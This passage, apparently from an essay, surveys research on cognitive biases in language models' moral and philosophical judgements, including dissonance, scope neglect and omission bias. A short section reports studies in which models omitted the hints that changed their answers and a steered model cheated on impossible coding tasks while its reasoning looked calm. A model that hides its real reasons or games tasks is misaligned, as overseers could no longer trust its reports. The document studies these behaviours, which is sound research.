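The first part has a simple explanation, which Lehr and colleagues considered. A model predicts text from the text before it, so a favourable essay makes favourable ratings more likely. They argued that this couldn't explain the effect of choice, which remained after they controlled for essay quality. *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* objected that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can have extreme effects, and that essays shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written them. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered that new data refuted the claim about authorship, and that they had claimed only that the model mimics dissonance.

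The human effect that GPT-4o supposedly mimics may not be real. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* reported an experiment in 39 labs with 4,898 people. Writing the essay changed people's attitudes, but having a choice about it made no significant difference. Some psychologists attribute this result to the replication's methods. If the result is right, GPT-4o's behavior was closer to how psychology textbooks describe people than to how people actually behave. A model could have learned the textbook version from its training text, but the experiments don't test this.

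Newer models also change their answers in response to earlier text, including text they didn't write. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety before and after ten rounds of debate with another model. GPT-5 changed its stated beliefs in 55 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 25 per cent. Just reading long political texts changed Grok 4's answers to 27 per cent of political questions. These results show that a model's view on a contested question can depend heavily on what it read beforehand. They don't measure error, since a good argument ought to change a reasoner's mind.

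### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

A person's explanation of a moral view may have little to do with why she holds it. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a questionnaire that secretly reversed some of the moral statements they had just rated. When asked to discuss their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had originally marked.

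Models that write out their reasoning can rationalise in the same way. In early 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to questions they gave models. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so only 39 per cent of the time.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied what happens inside three small open models when they rationalize. They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and counted its reasoning as motivated if the hint changed its answer to the suggested one. One hint was an expert's opinion. Since an expert's opinion is evidence, the models were at fault only for leaving it out of their reasons. The most effective hint was a planted answer that the model appeared to have given already, followed by a request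 to explain it. This is close to what Hall and colleagues did with people.

The models followed hints least often on algebra problems and much more often on common-sense questions. Philosophical questions are probably more like the common-sense questions, since a model can't check its answer by calculation.

The researchers also trained a program, called a probe, to detect motivated reasoning from a model's internal activity. They used only cases where the written reasoning didn't mention the hint. Using activity from before the model wrote any reasoning, the probe predicted whether the hint would change the model's answer. It was about as accurate as another language model that read the finished reasoning, so the outcome was at least partly predictable before the reasoning was written. The probe may have partly detected uncertainty in the model, which makes its answer easier to change. The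 results may also differ for larger models.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model, shows some evidence of hidden influences. When Anthropic strengthened its "desperate" pattern, the model cheated more on impossible programming tasks, but its reasoning sometimes stayed calm and methodical. A reader of a philosophical argument from such a model couldn't rely on a calm tone or orderly steps to show what had produced the conclusion.

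Researchers can look for these influences by asking a model the same question with and without the suspected cause, in separate conversations, as often as they like. This is much harder with a philosopher, who remembers the question. But this method only detects influences that someone thinks to vary, and it would miss a bias that training had built into every answer.

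## Limits of memory, attention and time

A philosopher with no career to protect and no strong feelings about a question can still get it wrong because she loses track of the argument. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, they get tired, and they have to stop thinking at some point. Many psychologists think limits like these explain a good deal of human bias.

### Shortcuts that save effort

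Some biases may be the price of sensible shortcuts. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, proposed that researchers explain human thinking as good use of limited time and mental capacity. On this view, the best method for a problem is the one with the highest value of

(expected value of the answer) − (expected cost of reaching it),

where the cost includes whatever else the person could have done with the time and effort.

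In an invented example, a right answer is worth 10 points. A rule of thumb is right 80 per cent of the time and takes 1 point of effort, so using it is worth 8 − 1 = 7. Careful reasoning is right 95 per cent of the time but takes 4 points of effort, so it is worth 9.5 − 4 = 5.5. A person should use the rule of thumb, even though she will make four times as many mistakes. If thinking took a tenth as much effort, careful reasoning would be worth 9.1 and the rule of thumb 7.9, so she should switch to careful reasoning.

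Lieder and Griffiths apply this idea to many known biases. For example, people's numerical estimates tend to stay too close to their first guess, but if each adjustment takes time, stopping early can make sense. People also ignore most of what might bear on a question, and one analysis found that it is often best to consider only the one to three most relevant factors. People also remember hypotheses and reuse them on related questions.

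Similar shortcuts could affect philosophy. Someone who evaluates a long argument in her head may check the two or three premises that seem most important and accept the rest without checking them. Someone who has just condemned Push may also condemn Switch because that is quicker than thinking Switch through. But haste alone doesn't explain the order effect, which was about as large when Schwitzgebel and Cushman told people to reflect as when they didn't.

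Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how close people come to the best use of their resources. Another problem is that a researcher can make almost any bias look sensible by assuming that avoiding it would take a lot of time or mental effort. The explanation is convincing only when someone has measured that time or effort separately.

### What changes in a model

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) argues that limits on time, computation and communication shaped human thought, and that machines needn't share any of these. People learn everything they know from less than a million hours of experience. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens of text, and a person speaking that many words without a break would need more than 5,000 years. Engineers can also copy what one machine has learned directly to another,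 whereas people have to teach each other.

Some of these differences should help with philosophy. A model can have a whole book and a list of objections to it in its input while it answers, and it doesn't get tired by the hundredth objection. A developer can also run many copies on the same problem, but the copies have the same training, so they probably share many mistakes. Suppose a model's ratings of an act are 0.6 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 100 independent ratings reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, but the result is still about 0.6 points too high.

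Griffiths thinks that human limits also produced much of what is good about human thought, such as the habit of breaking problems into parts. His example is the Rubik's cube. A computer can store the shortest solution from every starting position in an enormous table, and none of these solutions takes more than 20 moves. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet.

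Moral principles are a little like the booklet. A principle such as the Doctrine of the Double Effect covers many cases, and people can remember it, teach it and argue about it. A system with a vast memory might judge every case separately, without deriving a principle. Its verdicts might be better, but people would find them much harder to check. The output of today's language models does include principles, presumably because their training text is full of them.

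### How much a model can work with at once

A model may have a long text in its input and still make poor use of it. Models from 2023 often missed a relevant passage in the middle of a long input that they would have used had it been near the beginning or end. Newer models accept much longer inputs but may not use every part equally well.

Models are also limited in what they can work with internally. According to global workspace theory, an influential account of the human mind, the brain does most of its work unconsciously and makes only a small selection of information available for reasoning and speech. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something with a similar role in Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal activity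 makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. This showed which words the model was disposed to produce, even if it never produced them. For example, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As it copied, the pattern for "nine" became active, followed by the pattern for "seven".

The researchers did find a limited capacity. About 25 patterns were typically active at once, and several of them could belong to a single idea. When the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were active at any point. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list became active within the first few words, including animals the model hadn't read yet. If the list then moved on to colours, the animals became inactive within a few words. The model could keep two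 concepts active at once, but it had trouble doing multi-step arithmetic while keeping another concept active.

The model's estimated capacity of six is close to common estimates of how many unrelated items a person can hold in mind, though this may be a coincidence. The real capacity may be larger, because the method misses ideas that don't fit in a single token. Exceeding the limit also has milder consequences for a model than for a person working from memory, because the words that drop out are still in the input.

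The limit matters most when a model reasons without writing anything down. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the active patterns, the model did much worse on mathematics problems it had to answer immediately, but its performance fell much less when it could write out its steps. Writing seems to help a model the way pen and paper help a philosopher.

### Judging each case afresh

A user can also start a new conversation for each story, so the model judges Switch without having read Push. The invented results below show what this would and wouldn't remove. A higher rating means the model judged diverting the boxcar morally worse.

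| What the model reads | Average rating of Switch |
|---|---|
| Switch, then Push, in one conversation | 3.0 |
| Push, then Switch, in one conversation | 4.0 |
| Switch alone, mentioning the five people first | 3.0 |
| Switch alone, mentioning the one person first | 3.6 |

Suppose that the first two rows also mention the five people first. The difference of 1.0 between them is then the effect of reading Push before Switch. This effect can't occur in the last two rows, because they have no earlier case. But those rows still differ by 0.6, because every story has to mention someone first. A new conversation removes the influence of earlier cases but not the influence of position within the prompt. The user could average the last two ratings to get 3.3, which wouldn't depend on which version she happened to choose. The average could still be wrong, because the design doesn't show what the right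 rating is.

Separate judgments can also contradict each other. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports an experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Each model chose between two gambles and separately valued each one. The models often chose the safer gamble, which had a modest prize, but put a higher value on the riskier one. They were often inconsistent even at their highest reasoning settings. People made the same kind of error in experiments in the 1970s.

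A user who wants consistent judgments has to let the model compare cases at some point, as reflective equilibrium requires. She could first get a separate verdict on each case, then show the model both cases and both verdicts, once in each order, and accept only the revisions it makes both times. This would take only a few extra conversations.

### Neglect of scale

In a well-known experiment, people said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and the average amounts were almost the same. Bentham's Bulldog attributes such neglect of scale to people's inability to picture large numbers, and suggests that AI systems could be different. A language model can multiply without picturing anything. But each person in the experiment saw only one of the three numbers, so they may have neglected scale because they had no other number to compare it with. A model that judges a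 single case in a new conversation also has nothing to compare it with.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested models in both situations. They asked models how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. In one condition the model rated each sum in a separate prompt. In another it also saw its previous ratings, and in a third it rated all the sums together. They summarised the results with an exponent ρ, where the strength of the rating is proportional to (amount)^ρ. An exponent of 1 means ten times the money gets ten times the rating, and an exponent of 0 means the amount makes no difference.

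The table gives the exponents for GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, the two models tested in every condition. The last column is calculated from the exponents.

| Condition | Exponent ρ | Effect of ten times the money on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Each sum in a separate prompt | about 0.16 to 0.20 | 1.4 to 1.6 times as strong |
| Previous ratings visible | about 0.34 to 0.56 | 2.2 to 3.6 times as strong |
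| All sums in one prompt | 0.87 to 0.98 | 7.4 to 9.5 times as strong |

Seven other models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each sum only separately, and their exponents were also low. For people, the usual estimate is about 0.88, though it comes from their choices rather than their ratings. The models could take amounts into account, since most of them usually chose the option with the higher expected value when offered a gamble.

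Low exponents aren't necessarily mistakes here. A win of £12 probably doesn't feel sixty times as good as a win of 20 pence, and a model that sees only one sum has no information about how much of the scale to save for larger ones. But the result suggests that two remedies conflict. Putting each case in a new conversation keeps earlier cases from influencing it, but also removes the comparisons that help a model respond to size.

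Lives are a better test than money, because saving ten times as many people is plausibly about ten times as good. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested how much of a $5 budget 16 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, would give to victims of humanitarian crises. It reports "perfect quantity neglect", meaning that the number of victims made no difference to the donation. The small budget may be part of the reason, because a model that gives the full $5 to one child can't give more to a million children.

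Raiyan also studied the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one named person than to a group described by statistics. Across all the models, the effect was 0.22 standard deviations, about twice the average in an earlier review of experiments on people. A large replication with hypothetical donations found no effect in people.

Telling the models to think step by step increased their bias towards an identified victim from 0.15 to 0.41 standard deviations, which suggests that they weren't taking shortcuts to save effort. Only instructions to reason as a utilitarian reliably removed the bias. Models specialised for reasoning favoured the statistical victims instead. Raiyan points out that models learn from many humanitarian stories and appeals, which often focus on one victim. If that is the source of the bias, it has a different cause in models than in humans, and better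 memory or more time wouldn't remove it.

An early test, *Does Chat-GPT display 'Scope Insensitivity'?*, found that the spending GPT-3.5 recommended to address a company's problem didn't grow in proportion to the problem's size. Newer models do better on some tests of scale. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers and lakes at various levels of tax. A policy that delivers everything another policy does and more should be worth at least as much. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every test of this principle that the researchers could score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o often valued an improvement to a whole region less than the same improvement to just the local area within it.

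However, passing required only that the value not fall for the larger area. The region was about 25 times the size of the local area, but for one kind of improvement Sonnet 5's estimated value rose only from $1,155 to $1,463 a year. For the other two kinds it fell slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance. The estimates from human respondents also stayed almost the same, at $316 for the local area and $300 for the region. Valuing the two areas about equally may be reasonable advice to a household, which benefits most from clean water nearby and has a limited income, but it would be much less reasonable advice to a government choosing how many people to protect.

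These results support only part of what Bentham's Bulldog suggests. Models don't need to visualise large numbers, and they can respond very well to size when they have something to compare it with. But some models, like people, still neglect size when they judge one case at a time.

### Changing a view over years

Philosophers sometimes change their minds slowly. Hilary Putnam helped found functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, and later became one of its critics. A language model can revise an answer during a conversation, but its weights normally stay fixed after training, so the model itself doesn't retain a user's good objection for the next conversation.

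Developers replace models with newer versions, which may give different answers. This differs from a philosopher changing her mind, because the new training may have had nothing to do with the objections to the old answer. Users may not know that the model has changed. Alexander and Kling warn that the two newest models they tested have undated names, so anyone who repeats the test later may reach a different model.

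By 2026, some assistants could save notes from one conversation and use them in the next, which partly makes up for their lack of memory between conversations. But the notes are just more text in the model's input. A note that Switch is permissible may leave out the reasons for that verdict, so the assistant starts a later conversation with a conclusion it can't properly reconsider. Because the notes carry over, a user who wants an independent judgment has to turn the memory off.

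In one condition, Marks and Vollberg showed models their previous ratings, which gives a small example of what such notes might do. On average, the ratings became more proportional to the amounts, but they also varied more between runs, even of the same model. In some runs the ratings rose steadily with the amount, while in others nearly every gain got one rating and nearly every loss another. Saved notes might similarly help one copy of a model improve its views and lead another to build on an early mistake. But those runs involved small gambles, and assistants haven't kept notes for long enough to show whether they would revise a philosophical view for good reasons.

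## What models copy from human text and what later training adds

A language model can make the same mistake as a person for a different reason. Greene thinks people judge Push more harshly than Switch because it provokes a stronger emotional reaction. *A moral Turing test* put Greene's dilemmas to two early models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, and their answers showed the same difference. The models probably had no emotional reaction to either act, but they were trained on text written by people who have such reactions.

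### How a model copies a bias

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was right. Suppose that 70 per cent of the texts about some puzzle give a wrong answer and 30 per cent give the right one. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities has an average loss of

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61.

A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of

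−0.7 ln 0.05 − 0.3 ln 0.95 ≈ 2.11.

If a model became more accurate than the people who wrote its training text, training on that text would push it back towards their mixture of answers, because matching that mixture lowers the loss. The model learns only from what they wrote, so it makes no difference whether their errors came from haste, disgust or vanity.

A copied bias can also be stronger than the original. Developers often run models at a low "temperature" (T), a setting that makes likely words more likely by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. If 60 per cent of people give a biased one-word answer and a model copies that figure exactly, the odds of the biased answer are 1.5 to 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the odds rise to 1.5⁵ (about 7.6) to 1, and the model gives the biased answer 88 per cent of the time.

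This can't be the whole explanation for exaggerated biases. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found that GPT-4o judged people's competence by their faces more strongly than human participants did, even when it used a nine-point scale instead of choosing between two options. The result suggests that models may amplify the biases in their training data, but doesn't establish how.

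When a model copies a human error, imitation is a substitute cause, since the model lacks whatever misled the writers. But unlike with other substitute causes, the human error helps produce the model's error. Evidence about people is therefore more useful here than when a model flatters its users for reasons unrelated to a philosopher's career. If people often make a mistake in writing, a model trained on their writing will quite possibly make it too.

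Whether a model copies a human mistake depends on how common the mistake is in text, which may differ from how common it is in experiments. People who write about the trolley problem have usually thought about it longer than people who answer a questionnaire about it, and many texts describe well-known biases to warn against them. A model might therefore answer correctly when a question looks like a textbook exercise but make the usual mistake when the same question comes up in an everyday story.

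Developers can't easily filter such mistakes out. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that balancing the training data can reduce a social bias, but cognitive biases are harder to correct because they are pervasive in language and someone has to decide what should replace them. It suggests judging a bias by how well it works in practice. That test may work for a shortcut used in medicine or business, but it gives little guidance on a bias in judgments about free will.

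### Human mistakes in logic

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, gave three generations of OpenAI's models 61 problems in reasoning and decision-making. In one problem, a hand of cards contains at least an ace and a queen, or at least a king and a jack. It also contains an ace. Most people conclude that it contains a queen, but it might contain an ace, a king and a jack instead.

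The researchers explain this mistake with the erotetic theory of reason ("erotetic" means "concerning questions"). People treat the first statement as a question about which of two hands they have, and the second as its answer. The ace fits the hand with the queen, so they forget the other possibility. The same shortcut works on many problems, such as concluding that there is a king when told that an ace means there is also a king, and that there is an ace. A model could therefore learn the shortcut from examples of good reasoning and then make the human mistakes, even if its training text contained few of them.

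The researchers asked each model what followed from the premises and, separately, whether a particular conclusion followed.

| Result | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced a correct answer | 56% | 48% | 64% |
| Produced the typical human mistake | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Produced some other answer (the remainder) | 26% | 19% | 2% |
| Endorsed a correct answer | 48% | 52% | 72% |
| Endorsed the typical human mistake | 18% | 23% | 20% |

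GPT-4 gave more correct answers than GPT-3 and also made more of the typical human mistakes, while other answers almost disappeared. This would be expected if the models had become better at predicting how people reason. But the evidence is limited, because there were only 61 problems and the models did not become significantly more likely to endorse the human mistakes when someone else proposed them.

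These models are now old. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, on 383 new problems. A program generated the problems so that the theory predicted a human mistake on every one, and set them in unfamiliar stories, such as one about an alchemist's substances. The researchers ranked the models by their scores on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Higher-ranked models got no more of the problems right, but a larger share of their errors were the predicted human ones, with a modest correlation of 0.36. The prompts asked for succinct answers and the reasoning models had a small allowance for thinking, so models that reason at length might do better.

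Richardson and colleagues also reversed the order of the premises. People make the card mistake less often when they learn about the ace first, since it is hard to treat a statement as the answer to a question that hasn't come up yet. Reversing the premises also reduced the predicted mistakes in many models. A model that had only memorised popular wrong answers would have no obvious reason to behave like this on new problems. The models may instead have learned something like the human procedure, in which case they and humans would make the mistake partly for the same reason. However, language models read text in order, so the order of the premises might affect them for a different reason.

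Even a model that reasons like a person may not correct its mistakes the way a person does. In *Why AI still isn't getting into Oxford*, Koralus describes a question he uses in admissions interviews. If most cats are physicists and most cats are blue, does it follow that some cats are blue physicists? It does, because two majorities of the same group must overlap. Nearly all applicants who get this wrong correct themselves when he asks how many cats out of 100 must be blue. The chatbots he tried were less stable, and irrelevant questions could make them change their answers again. This was an informal test of early chatbots, and newer reasoning models hold their positions better under pressure.

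People also tend to accept an argument because they believe its conclusion, which is called belief bias. "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" can sound convincing, but the same reasoning would prove that dogs are flowers. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported similar effects in language models in 2022. Imitation could easily produce these effects, because a model learns that true sentences about roses are common in text and so may give "roses are flowers" a high probability whether or not the premises support it.

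### Eight biases in 45 models

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, looked for a wider range of human biases. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios about eight biases, varied the details, and collected more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models. The models' average rates of bias-consistent answers ranged from 17.8 to 57.3 per cent, and larger models tended to have lower rates. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases but made models more likely to attribute people's behaviour to their character rather than their circumstances.

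These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often a model would give such answers by chance. In the paper's example of framing, a patient chooses between a surgeon with an 11 per cent mortality rate and one with an 83 per cent success rate. The first surgeon is better, but a model that chose at random would pick the second half the time. So giving the biased answer to 50 per cent of such questions wouldn't show that a model favours it, though it would still make the model a bad adviser.

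Some of the supposedly biased answers are also defensible. In another example, someone can take 100 coins or a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning 200 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, but a person who needs the coins could sensibly take the 100. The paper also calls it biased to guess that the person in smart trousers is the therapist and the one in overalls is the electrician, though clothes are surely some evidence of a person's job.

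The results do show that human biases appear unevenly in models. Two of Microsoft's models, phi-4 and Phi-3.5-mini, gave the answer that fitted confirmation bias only about 1 per cent of the time. On framing, phi-4 gave the biased answer 18 per cent of the time and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini 74 per cent. Someone who knew only that people are prone to both biases would not have predicted that confirmation bias would be nearly absent in these models, or that they would differ so much on framing.

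### Inaction and the answer "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies that compared models directly with people. The models either advised someone or answered as a person would.

The first used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the assistant version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Nine of the dilemmas, such as whether to save water during a drought, set self-interest against the good of a group. On these, the models chose the altruistic option more often than people did. The other 13, such as whether to permit medically assisted suicide, set the benefits of an act against a moral rule. Here the models usually favoured inaction, and their omission bias was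 stronger than people's.

The models' altruism may partly reflect a preference for inaction. In dilemmas such as whether to leave a job you hate but that helps many people, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant leaving things as they were.

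A second study, with 474 people, replicated the omission bias and found that most of the models also had a bias towards answering "no". The two biases are easy to confuse. A person who thinks a worker should stay in her job will answer "no" to "Should she quit?" and "yes" to "Should she stay?". A model with a strong enough bias towards "no" will answer "no" to both, so its advice depends on how the question is worded. An earlier preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gave the number of people as 490 and named GPT-4o as the only model without the bias towards "no".

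A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. 404 Media reports that reversing the question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

Imitation might explain the omission bias, since people have it too, although it would also have to explain why the models' version was stronger. It is a poor explanation for the bias towards "no", which the people in these studies hardly showed. (Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, attributes that bias to features of the question rather than to moral judgment.)

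### Pretraining or later training

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the assistant, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the assistant had strong omission and yes–no biases and the other two did not. Cheung's team concluded that both biases probably come from the training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

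A base model may seem unbiased only because it barely understands that it should answer the question. It may then answer almost at random, and random answers don't favour inaction. Centaur makes the conclusion more convincing, because it was trained further to make choices in experiments and didn't develop the same biases. But all three versions belong to one family of models. The assistant had also been through several kinds of training, so the comparison can't show whether its biases came from raters preferring cautious answers, developers writing cautious examples, or something else.

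Omission bias in these models may come from later training rather than imitation. Developers have reason to discourage an assistant from recommending drastic acts, and a model might generalise this into a preference for inaction. That is a guess, but it would explain why the bias was stronger in the assistant than in people.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of examples that developers had used to teach these models to follow instructions. They trained each base model on each set three times and measured 32 biases in the resulting models. Models trained on the same examples should have similar biases if the examples were the main source of bias, whereas models with the same base should have similar biases if pretraining was.

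Models with the same base were more alike than models trained on the same examples. On a measure of how well a grouping fits, where 1 is a perfect fit, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by examples scored 0.028, and grouping at random scored 0.014. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained. A score of 0.104 is still low, so grouping by base model leaves most of the differences between models unexplained.

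Their results for belief bias suggest how both papers could be right. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. The scores for the original models, before the researchers exchanged the examples, were:

| Test | OLMo, base | OLMo, after training on examples | T5, base | T5, after training on examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

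The base models had almost no measurable belief bias, and it appeared only after further training. But when the researchers swapped the examples, most versions of OLMo still had negative scores on valid arguments and most versions of T5 had positive ones. The base model seems to have determined the direction of the bias, and later training made it measurable. Itzhak and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a latent bias, which a model acquires in pretraining, and the bias that appears in its answers.

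This doesn't show that the latent bias came from human text. OLMo and T5 differ in internal design as well as training data, and either difference might explain why they reacted differently to the same examples. The experiment also didn't include preference training, which may matter for omission bias.

Some biases may be visible without later training. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* found that models favoured options that had done well compared with their alternatives, sometimes over options that paid more. It also presents preliminary evidence of this bias in models that had received neither instruction training nor human feedback. Much of the sycophancy discussed earlier also seems to begin before preference training. Together, these findings make it unlikely that all model biases have a single origin.

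### The injured deer

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured omission bias on a larger set of dilemmas. In one, you have hit a deer with your car and it lies badly injured on the road. A friend who knows how to kill it humanely is with you. The model is given two versions of the story and decides what you should do in each.

| Version | Question | Result of answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
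| Your friend waits for your instruction | Will you have your friend euthanise the deer? | The deer goes on suffering |
| Your friend will go ahead unless you stop them | Will you stop your friend from euthanising the deer? | The deer dies quickly |

Answering "yes" and then "no" is consistent with the view that the deer should die, and answering "no" and then "yes" is consistent with the view that it should live. Answering "no" both times counts as omission bias, because the model chooses inaction whatever happens to the deer. Answering "yes" both times counts as action bias.

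The researchers rewrote moral dilemmas from an earlier collection in this way and had a language model answer them as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a Kantian. They kept the 218 dilemmas on which at least two simulated philosophers consistently favoured opposite outcomes. This selection raised the average rate of omission bias across eight models to about 30 per cent, compared with 17 per cent on a random sample from the whole collection.

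The rates for individual models ranged from 6.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0 per cent for Gemma 3 12B, both from Google. In each of the three families where the researchers tested two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% (12 billion parameters) | 29.8% (27 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% (8 billion) | 11.0% (70 billion) |
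| Qwen3.5 | 27.4% (9 billion) | 16.5% (27 billion) |

A low rate of omission bias doesn't always mean good judgment. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed action bias on 22.7 per cent of the dilemmas, the highest rate of the eight models. Gemma 3 12B was consistent on only 44 per cent of the dilemmas, below the 50 per cent expected from random answers.

In this test, unlike in Cheung and colleagues' study, inaction always corresponds to "no", so a model that tends to say "no" gets the same result as one that prefers inaction. Some of the measured omission bias may therefore be a bias toward answering "no". The researchers also didn't test people on these dilemmas, so the rates can't show whether the models did worse than a human adviser would.

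Lee and colleagues then tried four ways of getting the models to think before answering. The table gives the averages for all eight models.

| Instruction | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, then answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
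| Answer, imagine the reversed situation, then answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Instructions helped when they let the model consider principles or outcomes before answering. Those that asked for a tentative answer first made matters worse, and the researchers suggest that the model's later reasoning may have rationalised that answer. Asking the model to imagine the reverse of a case had the worst effect, even though philosophers often advise students to do this. Thinking step by step reduced omission bias, but an increase in action bias offset about half of the reduction. Stating a principle first lowered omission bias in six models but raised it in two, including Llama 3.1 8B, where it rose from 49.1 to 89.6 per cent.

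Several of the eight models date from 2024 or early 2025. The researchers also tested five others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. Rates of omission bias among these five ranged from 6.0 per cent for GPT-4o to 25.2 per cent for GLM-4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 17.9 per cent, so the bias was not confined to small or very old models. However, none of the models tested was among the most capable available by October 2026, and the trend with size gives some reason to expect lower rates in models that were.

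### Whether models repeat philosophers' opinions

A model might also copy its philosophical opinions from its training text. If it simply repeated the most common views there, its agreement with philosophers would not be evidence that those views are right.

Models don't simply reproduce the general public's moral opinions. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) compared the answers of 15 models with people's, using an enlarged version of a questionnaire about utilitarianism. Most models applied consistent moral criteria, but their judgments often differed from people's. This doesn't rule out imitation, since a model might have learned its views from philosophers or from examples its developers wrote.

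Lee and colleagues also compared their eight models' answers with those of the five simulated philosophers, and found that the models differed in which philosophers they tended to agree with. But a model told to reason like Kant may be a poor guide to what Kantians think, and another model's agreement with its answers doesn't show where that other model's opinion came from.

A model's answer to a forced choice may not express a stable opinion. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral questions could change when they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgments and how closely these match people's could not be upheld.

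A survey of models' opinions would reveal little about their reasoning, because imitation alone could produce their answers. In Newcomb's problem, for example, more philosophers favour taking both boxes than taking only one, so a model that copied their answers would usually take both at a low temperature. A model whose training text contained more writing by people like Dai might take only one.

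Changing the amounts of money would be more informative. Suppose the open box holds $900,000 instead of $1,000, the closed box still holds $1,000,000 or nothing, and the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. The calculation that one-boxers usually rely on then gives an average of $900,000 for taking the closed box alone and $900,000 + $100,000 = $1,000,000 for taking both. A model that takes one box in the original problem because of that calculation should now take both. If it still takes one box and cites the same calculation, it has probably learned the conclusion without learning how to apply the argument.

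## Errors that models make and people do not

Cheung and colleagues found a bias toward answering "no" in most of the models they tested, but hardly any in people. This is an example of *response-form bias*, a pull toward an answer because of its word, label, position or affirmative role, whatever its content. People have this kind of bias too, and survey researchers have known for decades that their answers shift with the wording of a question and the order of the options. But in some models it is so strong that researchers can learn very little about the models' moral views from a single yes-or-no answer.

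### What a yes-or-no answer mixes together

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 moral dilemmas. In every dilemma, one option does more good but breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone, and the other keeps the rule. Most models ran at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. Together they gave about 1.35 million answers, each in a new conversation. The main results cover 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

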